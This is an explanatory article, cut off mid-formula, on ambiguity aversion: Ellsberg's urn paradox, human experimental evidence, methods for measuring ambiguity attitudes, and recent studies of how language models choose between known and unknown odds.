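# Ambiguity attitudes of language models: the effects of post-training, chain-of-thought reasoning and persona prompts

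## Known odds, unknown odds and how language models are trained

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for betting on known odds over unknown odds when nothing suggests that the unknown odds are worse. Economists and psychologists have studied it in people since the early 1960s. More recently, researchers have begun to offer similar bets to language models, the systems behind chatbots. A language model learns from text that people wrote, so it might pick up their dislike of unknown odds. It also goes through several rounds of further training and often reasons in writing before it answers, and either of these could weaken or strengthen the dislike.

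### Ellsberg's two urns

The standard example comes from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961). One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 balls, each red or black, but the player does not know how many are red. The player bets on a colour, draws one ball, and wins $100 if the ball is that colour. According to *Ellsberg 1961* (Moscati, 2024), most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred the known urn both when betting on red and when betting on black. A minority preferred the unknown urn both times.

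Neither pattern fits any single belief about the unknown urn. Let p be the probability that the player gives to drawing red from it.

- Preferring the known urn for red means that ½ > p.
- Preferring the known urn for black means that ½ > 1 − p, and so p > ½.

The two choices contradict each other because they require the same probability to be both below and above one half. A dislike of gambling cannot explain this, since the contradiction requires only that the player value $100 more than nothing, as Eichberger and Pirner (2018) point out in *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space*. Either choice alone would be consistent, because someone who suspects that the unknown urn is less than half red should avoid it when betting on red. A single question about one colour therefore cannot reveal ambiguity aversion in a person or a language model.

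Ellsberg also described a version with one urn, which many later experiments use. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. People tend to prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets is the first pair with the same $100 prize for yellow added to both bets, which should not reverse the preference.

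*Risk* means uncertainty with stated probabilities, as with the known urn or a fair die. *Ambiguity* means uncertainty with unknown or only partly known probabilities. An *ambiguity attitude* is how a chooser responds to unknown odds. The chooser may be averse, neutral or seeking, and may be more or less sensitive to how likely the event is. Under *subjective expected utility* (SEU), a theory the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1954, a rational chooser assigns a single probability to each event, multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, and takes the option with the highest total. *Expected-value consistency* is a simpler and stricter standard that requires choosing the option with the higher probability-weighted payoff, whatever the wording.

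A subjective expected utility (SEU) chooser with no reason to favour either colour is indifferent between Ellsberg's urns. The unknown urn has 101 possible compositions, and Aydogan, Berger and Théroude (2023) show in *More Ambiguous or More Complex?* that, under symmetric beliefs, the chance of winning averages one-half across them. If the prize on the unknown urn is raised to $101, this chooser should switch to it.

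People also violate expected utility theory under risk. The economist Maurice Allais offered a choice between 100 million francs for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people take the certain sum. Most also prefer a 10% chance of 500 million to an 11% chance of 100 million, and no assignment of utilities is consistent with both choices. Because every probability is stated, these choices don't measure attitudes to ambiguity. Most experiments on language models also use stated odds, so they don't measure them either. In people, at least, attitudes to risk are a poor guide to attitudes to ambiguity. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, measured both in the same participants and found no significant correlation.

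### What people choose

A little over half of people avoid the unknown urn in the classic experiment. Oechssler and Roomets (2014), in *A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity*, collected 40 experiments with Ellsberg's urns and found a median of 58.5% ambiguity-averse participants. The published version of their survey has 39 studies and a median of 59%, according to Eichberger and Pirner. The results range from 8% to 93%. Some of the aversion may be tie-breaking, since indifferent participants have to choose an urn and may pick the one with known odds. In the experiments that checked for a strict preference, for instance by paying more for the unknown bet, the average was 51.2%.

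Those figures come mostly from bets with middling chances of winning money. Kocher and colleagues also tested unlikely events and losses. They filled an opaque bag with 100 coloured chips, in two possible colours for a one-in-two event and ten for a one-in-ten event, and let people win or lose €20. Participants picked their own colour before hearing about the bets, so they had no reason to suspect the experimenters of rigging the bag against them. In a follow-up task, the researchers measured each person's matching probability, the stated chance of winning (or losing) that the person found as good as the unknown one. This let them set aside participants who were neutral or could not be distinguished from neutral.

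| Bet | Chose unknown odds: everyone | Chose unknown odds: clearly non-neutral people |
|---|---|---|
| Win €20, one chance in two | 38.9% | 15.4% |
| Win €20, one chance in ten | 57.7% | 71.4% |
| Lose €20, one chance in two | 47.9% | 64.7% |
| Lose €20, one chance in ten | 63.0% | 28.0% |

The right-hand column shows a fourfold pattern. People avoid unknown odds for likely gains and unlikely losses, and seek them for unlikely gains and likely losses. Each group had only 17 to 26 people, but Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015), in *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, found the same pattern with bets on stock indices. Aydogan and colleagues also describe ambiguity seeking as common for unlikely events and for losses. This seems to be partly because people treat unknown chances as closer to fifty-fifty than they are, and so overestimate the chance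 of an unlikely gain.

The pattern in the left-hand column is less clear, because most participants had no strong attitude. Depending on the bet, between 63% and 78% of them counted as neutral. Even in the classic case, the median matching probability was 48%, so the typical participant would have given up only about two percentage points of winning chance to avoid the unknown bag. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Ever since Ellsberg*. They tested the full set of axioms behind SEU and found people's choices as consistent with expected utility under unknown odds as under stated ones, though individuals differed widely.

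"Human-like" must therefore mean mildly averse to unknown odds when gains are likely and somewhat drawn to them in other cases, with many people close to neutral. A language model that always avoided the unknown option would be more averse than people are.

### Is the aversion a mistake?

Theorists have disagreed about this from the start, and the disagreement decides whether a model that loses its aversion has improved.

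Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that ambiguity aversion is a mistake because anyone who treats Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs and an aversion to information, which most economists would call absurd. Oechssler and Roomets trace an older objection to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. A player can toss a coin, bet on red if it lands heads and on black if it lands tails, and then draw from the unknown urn. If p is the share of red balls, the chance of winning is ½p + ½(1 − p), which is exactly one half whatever the urn contains. A player who may pick the colour can therefore get the same odds from the unknown urn as from the known one, but this does not help if the experimenter has fixed the colour.

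In *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, Chen suggests that the mistake comes from a habit of being wary of bets against better-informed people. The habit is sensible outside the laboratory, and participants may apply it in experiments, where it doesn't help them, because somebody else usually knows, or could know, what is in the urn. When Chen let other participants generate the ambiguity, which removed the experimenter's advantage, people came to prefer the ambiguous bet.

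That result is striking but not conclusive. Oechssler and Roomets also tried to remove the informed opponent. Their participants hammered nails into a board, and rubber balls bouncing down through the nails determined the mix of colours, so not even the experimenters could know it in advance. Around 40% of participants were still averse, roughly the same share as in a comparison group facing an urn that a person could have rigged. Suspicion probably explains some of the aversion in some experiments, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

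The defence of ambiguity aversion starts from Savage's own view that an axiom is rational if a person who thinks it over wants to obey it. Ellsberg looked for people who understood the axioms, saw that their choices broke them, and did not want to choose differently. He found several among the leading theorists of the day, including Savage. Ellsberg wrote that they had decided "to satisfy their preferences and let the axioms satisfy themselves". He thought people who deliberately chose the unknown urn were just as reasonable.

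Another argument concerns evidence. Knowing that 50 of 100 balls are red supports a probability of one half, whereas someone who knows nothing about the mix reaches the same number only by default, without evidence for it. In a master's thesis at ETH Zürich, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, Formenti (2026) summarizes Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler's version of this argument. When the evidence does not single out one probability, they argue, any particular choice is arbitrary, and it may be more rational to admit this than to commit to a number for the sake of coherence.

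Gilboa and Schmeidler had already shown in 1989 how to choose consistently without committing to a number. Under their rule, *maxmin expected utility*, a chooser keeps a set C of admissible probabilities and values a bet f at its worst expected utility over that set:

V(f) = min over p in C of the expected utility of f under p

Suppose the chooser considers any probability of red between 0.3 and 0.7 possible, and count a win as 1 and a loss as 0. A bet on either colour is worth 0.5 with the known urn and 0.3 with the unknown urn. The worst case for a bet on red is that the unknown urn has few red balls, and the worst case for a bet on black is that it has many. Because these worst cases differ, the chooser can prefer the known urn for both bets without contradiction. If C contains only one probability, the rule reduces to SEU. Maxmin describes people poorly because a chooser who always considers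 the worst case never seeks ambiguity, whereas people sometimes do, especially when a win is unlikely.

The disagreement is over whether a chooser's bets must be coherent with one another even when the evidence supports no particular probability. Someone who thinks they must will see a model's move toward SEU as a gain in rationality, while someone who agrees with Ellsberg will see it as a change of policy and may prefer a medical or financial adviser that is more careful when information is missing.

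### How developers train language models

A language model begins as a *base model*, which developers train only to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. If a prompt describes the urns and stops before the answer, a base model continues in whatever way its training text makes likely, which might be a gambler's guess or a lecturer's proof. Developers then train it on examples of instructions and good answers to produce an *instruction-tuned model*. Many add *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which human raters compare answers, a separate model learns to predict their judgments, and developers adjust the language model to produce answers that the separate model scores highly. "Post-training" covers all training after the base stage.

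A *reasoning model* is trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers, usually through rewards for correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems. A *conversational model* is a post-trained chat model that answers without a chain of thought. Some models have a *thinking mode*, a switch that turns the written reasoning on or off without changing the weights (the numbers set by training). Comparing the two settings isolates the effect of reasoning much more cleanly than comparing two separate models, which may differ in size, data and most of their training. A *persona prompt* also leaves the weights unchanged. It tells the model to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a cautious retiree or an anxious investor, and a change in the answers shows how far the model's ambiguity attitude depends on the persona.

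Moscati counted more than 11,200 citations of Ellsberg's article on Google Scholar in January 2024, so the web text used to train a language model very probably includes the urn problem, the usual human answer and the proof that no assignment of probabilities is consistent with that answer. A model that gives the textbook answer to the original problem may therefore be repeating it from the training text, which complicates all of these comparisons.

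### Three hypotheses

Post-training and chain-of-thought reasoning may move models toward maximizing expected value. Training on mathematics rewards calculation, and a model that works through the urn problem in writing can calculate that both bets have a one-half chance of winning. It should then be indifferent between the bets when they pay the same, and choose the one with unknown odds if it pays slightly more. When the odds are stated, it should choose the bet with the higher expected payoff however the question is worded. Doing so would not show that it also maximizes expected value when the odds are unknown, since a model can multiply the probabilities it is given and still avoid a bet when one is missing.

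Training may instead preserve or strengthen the human aversion to unknown odds. Human text contains plenty of advice against betting on what one does not know, and human raters may like cautious answers. If so, the aversion should already appear in the base model and survive or grow through instruction tuning and RLHF. A model that has learned the full human attitude should also seek unknown odds on long shots. Avoiding unknown odds on all bets would look more like a general habit of caution that raters had rewarded.

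The remaining possibility is that the model has no stable attitude to change. Its choice might depend on which urn the prompt lists first, or on whether the story is about balls or stocks. People are not perfectly consistent either. About 73% of Kocher and colleagues' participants made the same choice when the classic bet was repeated later in the session, and some of the rest had no preference. But if a model reverses its choice whenever the order of the urns is swapped, a difference between its base and post-trained versions could come from the prompt as easily as from the training.

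## How an ambiguity attitude is measured

The quickest way to look for ambiguity aversion in a language model is to offer it one choice between two urns. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) did this with bets such as one that pays $30 if a ball drawn from the chosen urn is red. One urn holds 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other holds 50 red and black balls in an unknown mix. The paper's ambiguity-aversion index is the share of trials in which the model chooses the urn with the known mix, but a model with no ambiguity aversion could also score 100%.

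### What one choice leaves open

The bet on the known urn is worth ½ × $30 = $15 on average. If beliefs about the other urn are symmetric (for example, 10 red balls seem as likely as 40), a bet on that urn is also worth $15. An expected-value maximizer is therefore indifferent and may pick either urn every time.

Risk aversion gives no reason to prefer either urn. Whelan (2025) proves in *Ambiguity and the Variance of Gambles* that the variance of a win-or-nothing bet depends only on the average probability of winning, μ. For a $30 prize, the variance is 30² × μ(1 − μ), which is 225 for both urns because μ is 0.5 for each. Suppose the unknown urn is equally likely to be 20% or 80% red. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the variance for either mix is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which is less than the known urn's 0.25. Not knowing which mix it is adds 0.3² = 0.09, bringing the total to 0.25. Whelan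 suspects that some people avoid the unknown urn because they mistakenly perceive it as riskier.

This holds only for a single draw. If the player bets on red ten times from the same urn, replacing the ball each time, the variance of the number of wins is 2.5 for the known urn and 10.6 for the 20%-or-80% urn, because a bad mix lowers the chance of winning every bet. A cautious player could then prefer the known urn simply to avoid risk, so a prompt should make clear that there is only one draw.

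A single choice also doesn't rule out pessimism about red, since a chooser who thinks the unknown urn is 40% red values a bet on red from that urn at only $12.

### Breaking the tie

If a model bets on both colours, pessimism about one colour can't explain a preference for the known urn in both bets. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, ask a model to bet on red and then on black, choosing one of the two urns each time. But a model that is indifferent between the urns on both bets can still choose the known urn twice, because a forced choice can't show whether a preference is strict.

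In *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity* (2026), participants bet on a 15-ball version of Ellsberg's single urn. They choose their own colour and state the most they would stake for a chance to win 100 Czech crowns. Another question adds yellow as a winning colour, as in Ellsberg's second pair of bets. The stakes give more information than a choice alone, but each participant states one only for the colour they picked, and a low stake may reflect a general dislike of gambling.

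Researchers can also accept "indifferent" as an answer. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) quotes a version by the psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth, who first ask people which colour they would rather bet on in each urn. Most people are indifferent, which suggests that they give red a probability of one half in the unknown urn too. If they still prefer the known urn for a bet on red, pessimism about red is not the reason. This check is less reliable with a language model, which may answer "indifferent" because textbooks give that answer.

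The most reliable method is to make the known odds worse. If 24 of the 50 balls in the known urn are red, the known bet is worth $14.40, and an expected-value maximizer with a symmetric belief about the unknown urn must switch to it. A chooser who stays with the known urn gives up expected winnings to avoid unknown odds. A researcher can measure how much the chooser will give up by reducing the number of red balls further until the chooser switches.

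### Matching probabilities

The switching point is the chooser's matching probability. Suppose it is 0.42 for red and 0.42 for black. The draw must be red or black, so an ambiguity-neutral chooser's two matching probabilities would add up to 1. These add up to 0.84, so the aversion index is 1 − 0.84 = 0.16. On each $30 bet, the chooser treats a chance that averages 50% as if it were 42%, and so gives up 0.08 × $30 = $2.40.

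This measure separates aversion from pessimism. A neutral chooser who thinks the urn is 40% red has matching probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60, which still add up to 1. The measure also separates aversion from attitudes to risk, because both bets pay the same prize or nothing, so how much the chooser values $30 doesn't affect the comparison.

Researchers usually find a person's switching point with a list of choices. In *Ambiguity Attitudes about Investments*, Anantanasuwong, Kouwenberg and colleagues (2019) surveyed about 300 Dutch investors. One option paid €15 if the Amsterdam stock index fell by at least 4% in a month, and the other paid €15 with a stated chance that rose from row to row. If someone prefers the stock bet to a 20% chance but not to a 30% chance, the researchers record a matching probability of 25%. If the same person's matching probability for the opposite event is 55%, the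 ambiguity index is 1 − 0.25 − 0.55 = 0.20.

Two events reveal aversion but not the other half of an ambiguity attitude, sensitivity to likelihood. For that, Aurélien Baillon and co-authors proposed a method in 2018 that uses three events, exactly one of which will happen. Anantanasuwong and colleagues, for example, used a fall of at least 4%, a rise of at least 4%, and anything in between. The researcher finds six matching probabilities, one for each event and one for each pair of events. Let ms be the average for single events and mc the average for pairs. Both Anantanasuwong and colleagues and Henkel (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on the Relationship between Perceived Ambiguity and Likelihood Insensitivity*, give the two indices as

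b = 1 − (mc + ms)

a = 3 × [1/3 − (mc − ms)]

The index b measures aversion. It is positive for an averse chooser, zero for a neutral one and negative for one who seeks ambiguity. The index a measures insensitivity, the tendency to treat likely and unlikely events alike. The researcher doesn't need to know what the chooser believes, because the probabilities of the three events add up to 1 and so always average 1/3, while those of the pairs always average 2/3. *Belief hedges*, a follow-up to the 2018 paper, generalizes this idea to other sets of events in which unknown beliefs cancel out.

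Suppose ms = 0.36 and mc = 0.56. Then b = 1 − 0.92 = 0.08 and a = 3 × (0.333 − 0.20) = 0.40. The matching probability should rise by 33 percentage points from a single event to a pair, but it rises by only 20, which is 40% less than it should. The table compares this chooser with three others.

| Chooser | ms | mc | b (aversion) | a (insensitivity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
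| Takes 8 points off every event | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0 |
| The worked example | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Treats every event as 50–50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |

The last row matters for language models because a model that gives "50%" for anything uncertain looks neutral in the two-colour test and also has b = 0 here. Only the value of a shows that the model ignores how likely the events are.

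One way to interpret the indices is as a softer version of the worst-case rule, maxmin expected utility. The chooser starts from a best-guess probability π, distrusts it to a degree δ, and puts a weight α on the worst case and 1 − α on the best case. The matching probability is then

m = (1 − δ)π + (1 − α)δ

In this model, a = δ and b = (2α − 1)δ. The values δ = 0.4 and α = 0.6 fit the worked example. With them, the formula gives 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.36 for a one-in-three event and 0.56 for a two-in-three event. So this chooser has considerable doubt about the odds but is only slightly pessimistic about them.

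In a study by Anantanasuwong and colleagues, about 65% of investors were averse to the ambiguity of a typical investment and about 30% sought it. Henkel found that a sample made up mostly of German students slightly sought ambiguity when betting on the weather, with an average b of about −0.13. Their average a was about 0.5 for weather four days ahead and about 0.67 for eight weeks ahead, while b hardly changed. A language model can therefore be "human-like" on one index and not on the other, and the human benchmark for b depends on what the bet is about.

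Researchers can also vary prices instead of odds. Dembo and colleagues analysed an experiment in which 154 people repeatedly divided money among three assets. One asset paid out with a known chance of one third, and the other two shared the remaining two thirds in unknown proportions. Holding equal amounts of those two removes all exposure to the unknown odds, so a person who keeps doing so when one of them is cheaper is paying to avoid ambiguity. The repeated choices also let the researchers measure how much money people wasted by contradicting themselves, which all but 20 of them did. A model of ambiguity aversion was the better fit for 42.9% of people, and a model with fixed, equal probabilities was the better fit for 44.8%. A test of a language model also needs to check for consistency, since erratic answers can look like an ambiguity attitude.

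### Bets where the unknown urn is never worse

Some newer experiments remove the tie by giving the unknown urn an advantage. In the two-ball version, the player draws a ball, puts it back, draws again from the same urn, and wins if the colours match. If p is the share of red balls, the chance of winning is

p² + (1 − p)² = ½ + 2(p − ½)²

The chance of winning is exactly one half for a 50–50 urn and higher for any other mix. With 60 red balls and 40 blue, for example, it is 52%. The unknown urn is at least as good as the known one whatever it contains, so choosing the known urn is *dominated*. The worst-case rule doesn't justify that choice either, because the two urns are tied in the worst case.

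Many people make this choice anyway. Jabarian and Lazarus (2023), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, asked 708 Americans how much they would accept in place of various bets with a $3 prize. On average, they valued the two-ball bet at $1.10 with the known urn and $1.01 with the unknown urn, and 44.6% valued it more with the known urn. The paper's headline figure of 55% is the share who valued a simple one-ball bet with known odds (average value $1.18) above the two-ball bet with the unknown urn. The 44.6% figure is the better measure of ambiguity aversion, because the bets behind the 55% figure also differ in complexity, and participants on average valued the one-ball bet above the two-ball bet with the known urn, although both win exactly half the time.

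Misunderstanding explains at most part of this. When Jabarian and Lazarus offered two-ball bets on urns with 40–60, 60–100 or 95–100 red balls, 147 of 179 people ranked them correctly, valuing the most lopsided urn highest. The group that saw these bets was no less averse to the unknown urn than the other participants. But the experiment could not rule out that people imagined the mix changing between draws. If the urn were 70% red for one draw and 30% red for the other, the colours would match only 42% of the time, and ordinary caution about the worst case would explain why people avoided it. Jabarian and Lazarus's conclusion that people dislike ambiguity for its own sake is plausible but not fully established.

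Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, reached a similar result with a design closer to Ellsberg's. Participants could bet on white, which had a known 49% chance of winning, or on green or yellow, drawn from an urn with an unknown mix of those two colours. The 49% avoids ties, since at least one of green and yellow must have a chance of 50% or more. Participants chose in advance how they would bet after seeing each possible result of two draws, with replacement, from the unknown urn.

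Of the 27 participants, 13 planned to bet on green after two greens, on yellow after two yellows, and on white after one of each. They would have had a better chance of winning after a mixed result by betting on green after green-then-yellow and on yellow after yellow-then-green. These two orders are equally likely whatever the urn contains, so if g is the share of green balls, the chance of winning after a mixed result is ½g + ½(1 − g) = 50%, compared with 49% for white. The order of the draws randomizes the bet between green and yellow, as the coin toss does in Raiffa's objection to ambiguity aversion.

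Of the 27 participants, 18 chose dominated plans, which neither SEU nor the standard models of ambiguity aversion allow. The sample is small, with a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 83% for the share. The puzzle is also harder than Ellsberg's, and Jabarian and Lazarus note that in an earlier version of the study such choices became less common after participants watched explanatory videos. Still, the result suggests that people's ambiguity aversion is partly a rule of thumb, which they follow even when choosing the unknown urn cannot leave them worse off. A language model should therefore make the same mistake if it copies people closely, but not if it follows the worst-case rule.

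### Problems specific to language models

All of these designs were made for people, and some of their assumptions fail for a model. For example, a model that always picks the first option looks completely ambiguity-averse if the prompt lists the known urn first and completely ambiguity-seeking if it lists it second. Averaged over both orders, the model picks the known urn 50% of the time, which looks like neutrality, so researchers should report each order separately. They should also swap the colours and the labels of the urns. Similarly, a model that habitually switches in the middle of a 0% to 100% choice list will seem to have a matching probability of one half. Putting each row in a separate prompt avoids this.

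Sample size also means something different for a model. The 708 people in the two-ball experiment each have their own attitude, but 708 answers from one model to one prompt show only how often that model gives each answer to that prompt. A narrow error bar around that result doesn't cover other wordings or other models. A high share of known-urn choices is also a poor measure of how strong the aversion is. Models with matching probabilities of 0.49 and 0.10 could both take the known urn in every trial of the $30 bet, although the first would give up 30 cents in expected winnings to avoid the unknown odds and the second would give up $12.

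The bets offered to a language model are also hypothetical. Economists pay participants according to their choices so that careless or insincere answers cost them money, but a language model has nothing to lose. Its answers may still be informative. Henkel asked people without payment how precise their probability estimates were, and their answers still changed as expected when the weather events were further in the future. Researchers can similarly test whether a model switches away from the known urn as that urn's odds get worse. But a model might also interpret a hypothetical bet as a request for advice, or as a question about what most people would do, and these interpretations call for different answers.

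Finally, the puzzle may have appeared in the model's training text. Bini and colleagues used published questions, including ones from Ellsberg and from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, because human answers were available for comparison. If a model recalls these questions, its answers could shift towards the human pattern or towards the answer that textbooks call rational. Changing the colours and numbers helps only a little, since a model can recognize the two urns under any description. Bets on unfamiliar events are a better safeguard. Matching probabilities are too, because a model that has memorized which urn people prefer has not necessarily learned the odds at which they would switch.

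## What language models choose between known and unknown urns

Language models offered Ellsberg's bets usually choose the known urn, and in some experiments they always do. The evidence comes from three papers from 2026. Bini and colleagues gave twelve models the version with two winning colours, and Tak and colleagues gave a smaller group a version in which only red wins. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) instead used urn bets to measure how closely a model's choices follow subjective expected utility.

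All three papers tested only models from 2025 or earlier. None compares a base model's urn choices with those of its post-trained version, so the papers cannot show at which stage of training this pattern of choices arises.

### The known urn, almost every time

In 2024, Bini and colleagues sent each model the same prompt 100 times. The prompt describes Ellsberg's two urns and offers a $20 prize, first for drawing red and then for drawing black. The model must name one urn for each color, because the prompt does not allow "indifferent" as an answer.

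The researchers tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, which they had picked as the best models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. All four chose the known urn for both colours in all 100 replies. An indifferent model that picked at random would have done so in about 25 of them. The four models therefore chose the known urn systematically, but they may only have been breaking ties in a fixed way.

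For the eight smaller and older models, including GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2, the paper shows the urn results only in a bar chart, without the numbers. It reports that answers to its six preference questions became more human-like in newer models, but only one of those questions involves unknown odds. Three are gambles with stated odds, and the other two, about shopping and waiting for money, involve no gamble. The trend therefore doesn't establish that ambiguity aversion increased.

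Tak and colleagues tested models with publicly available weights: Qwen3 from Alibaba, Llama 3.1 from Meta and Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI. Each model chose between the two 50-ball urns described earlier. The researchers varied the prize and the wording, and randomised the order of the urns. Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time. Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, strongly favoured it even in thinking mode, when it could have worked out that neither urn had an advantage. Because only red balls won the prize, a belief that the unknown urn held fewer of them could also explain these choices.

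The instruction-tuned version of Olmo 3 was one of two models that behaved differently. It chose each urn about equally often, but mostly because it was following the order of the options. The researchers call this a failure to respond to the task rather than neutrality. They are probably right, since the choices of the non-thinking models in the same paper often depended little on expected payoffs, even when the odds were stated. But the urn bets alone don't prove it, because a chooser who sees no difference between two bets may reasonably take whichever comes first.

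The other exception was Qwen3-8B, whose choices were erratic and varied considerably with thinking mode on or off. It has twice as many parameters as Qwen3-4B, but we can learn little about the effect of size from only two models. Their results do make it risky to assume that the whole Qwen3 family shares one ambiguity attitude.

### Other explanations for the choice

The two experiments have different weaknesses, and on some points each covers for the other.

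| Feature | Bini and colleagues | Tak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Winning colours | Red, then black | Red only |
| Order of the urns | Known urn always first | Random |
| Reasoning in writing before the choice | No | Only in thinking models |
| Choice of each word | Random, at temperature 0.5 | Always the likeliest |
| "Indifferent" allowed | No | No |

Bini and colleagues always put the known urn first in the prompt, so a model that always picked the first option would also have scored 100%. The paper's other results rule out that explanation. In a pair of questions about gambles with stated odds, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the second option in the first question and the first option in the second, while Llama 3 70B picked the second option both times. The models could still be picking the first option only when two bets seem equally good, which would fit all of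 these results. Tak and colleagues randomized the order, which rules this out for the models that stayed near the maximum in their study, but they tested different models.

The answers about red and black are also not independent, because a model writes both in a single reply and its choice for red is already in the text when it chooses for black. Despite instructions to treat the scenarios separately, a model that repeats its first answer will produce Ellsberg's pattern, whatever led to that answer. Sending the two questions in separate prompts would remove this problem.

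The required format also matters, because the model must choose an urn before it writes any explanation. Each answer begins with the choice, followed by a confidence score, an explanation of fewer than 50 words and a label for the reasoning as intuitive or analytical. The explanation may therefore justify the choice without having caused it, and the 100% figures describe choices made without any written calculation.

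In the sample prompt from Tak and colleagues, the options begin with "Known urn" and "Unknown urn", and the model has to answer by repeating one of them. Tak and colleagues fairly consider the prompt neutral in the information it gives, but the labels draw attention to the one feature that distinguishes the bets. A model might favour the word "known" for reasons that have little to do with gambling. A simple way to check would be to call the urns "left" and "right" and describe their contents separately.

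Finally, the sampling settings make a weak lean look strong. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, from a list of candidates with different probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how often the less likely candidates come up. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At 0.5, the setting that Bini and colleagues used, this means squaring them. A model that would choose the known urn 90% of the time at temperature 1 then chooses it

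0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.81 / 0.82 ≈ 98.8%

of the time. Tak and colleagues always took the likeliest word, which amounts to a temperature of zero. Under that rule, a model that answers directly and leans towards the known urn by only 51% to 49% will choose it on every trial.

This also affects their error bars, which assume independent random trials. Without random sampling, a repeated prompt produces the same answer, so answers vary only with the prize, the wording and the order of the options. The error bars are best understood as a rough guide to how much the answer varies across those prompts.

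The preference for the known urn still seems real, because it appears in models from several developers, in one experiment with two winning colours and in the other with a random order.

### Are the models more averse than people?

Tak and colleagues describe the models' aversion as far stronger than typical human levels. Four models scored 100%, compared with a median of about 59% in the classic human experiments, so the difference appears obvious. Whether the comparison is fair, however, depends on what counts as a participant.

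Bini and colleagues treat each of the 100 replies as a separate person. GPT-4's 100 simulated people all avoid the unknown urn, but about 41% of real people would not, so a researcher who used GPT-4 to simulate a survey would miss that group entirely.

Each model's 100 replies could equally represent one person answering the same question 100 times. There are then only four participants, all of them ambiguity-averse. If each had the human chance of 58.5% of being averse, all four would be averse with a probability of 0.585⁴, or about 12%, so the result would not be remarkable. The four models also aren't independent, since they learned from overlapping text. The consistency of each model's replies would be unusual in a person, since about a quarter of Kocher and colleagues' participants switched when the classic bet came up again.

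So the models reproduce the majority answer but not the spread of answers around it. The data support this better than the broader claim that the models are extremely averse to ambiguity.

Bini and colleagues and Tak and colleagues also tested only gains with about one chance in two, where people most often avoid unknown odds. People often prefer unknown odds when a gain is unlikely or when they face a loss, but neither experiment included such choices. A model with the full human attitude would therefore have given the same answers as a model that avoids anything labelled "unknown".

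Because the prizes vary, one could also test whether models become more ambiguity averse with higher stakes, as people did in earlier research cited by Tak and colleagues. But a model that already picks the known urn nearly every time for a small prize could hardly pick it more often for a large one, though its matching probability could still change with the stakes.

In both experiments, the models could choose the known odds without giving up any expected value. Tak and colleagues list strong ambiguity avoidance among the "systematic failures" that persist when models reason before answering, but it may not be a failure when the urns have equal expected value. In the same paper, Qwen3-4B in thinking mode follows expected value closely when the odds are stated, and its urn choices are consistent with that.

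Bini and colleagues have a similar problem with their categories. They label each answer "rational", "human-like" or "other", where "human-like" means irrational in the way most people are. Choosing the known urn twice counts as human-like, although it is rational for an indifferent chooser.

Even a strict preference for the known urn would not establish its cause, because people also choose known odds when another available bet is better in every possible case. Kuzmics and colleagues found these dominated choices just as common as ordinary Ellsberg choices. The classical theories of ambiguity aversion rule them out by assuming *monotonicity*, which means that a chooser never takes a dominated bet. Some newer theories drop this assumption. Neither urn experiment included a dominated bet, so neither can show whether language models would make the same mistake.

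### Measuring consistency with expected utility

Helzner measures, on a continuous scale, how closely a model's choices between urn bets conform to SEU. Many real decisions have no list of correct answers, and a good decision can turn out badly through bad luck, but an evaluator can still check whether a model's choices fit together as a stated theory requires. Helzner uses SEU as that theory, without arguing that it is the only correct one.

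The measure is a number called α (alpha), or *SEU sensitivity*. If η is the expected utility of an option, the chance of choosing option r from a set of options is

P(r) = exp(αη_r) / sum over all options s of exp(αη_s)

When α is zero, the chooser picks at random. As α increases, the chooser takes the option with the highest expected utility more often. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and one bet has a 60% chance of winning and another 50%. A chooser with α = 10 takes the better bet 73% of the time, and one with α = 50 takes it more than 99% of the time.

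Changing the temperature is a natural way to test this measure, because halving it would double α if the scores from which a model draws its answers rose in proportion to expected utility. Helzner varied the temperature for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two tasks, betting on Ellsberg-style urns and sorting insurance claims. Temperature had a structured effect on α in two of the four combinations of model and task, and the data did not support such an effect in the other two. Helzner presents this as a demonstration that the method works on real data and does not use it to rank the two models by rationality.

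Nor do the urn results measure ambiguity aversion. Helzner rules out that use because the formula has the wrong form for it. It assumes that the chooser has a single probability for each event, which is exactly what Ellsberg's pattern contradicts. The problem is easy to see with the two-colour bets. Let p be the chooser's probability of drawing red from the unknown urn. The formula then gives these chances of choosing the known urn:

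- for a bet on red, 1 / (1 + exp(−α(½ − p)))
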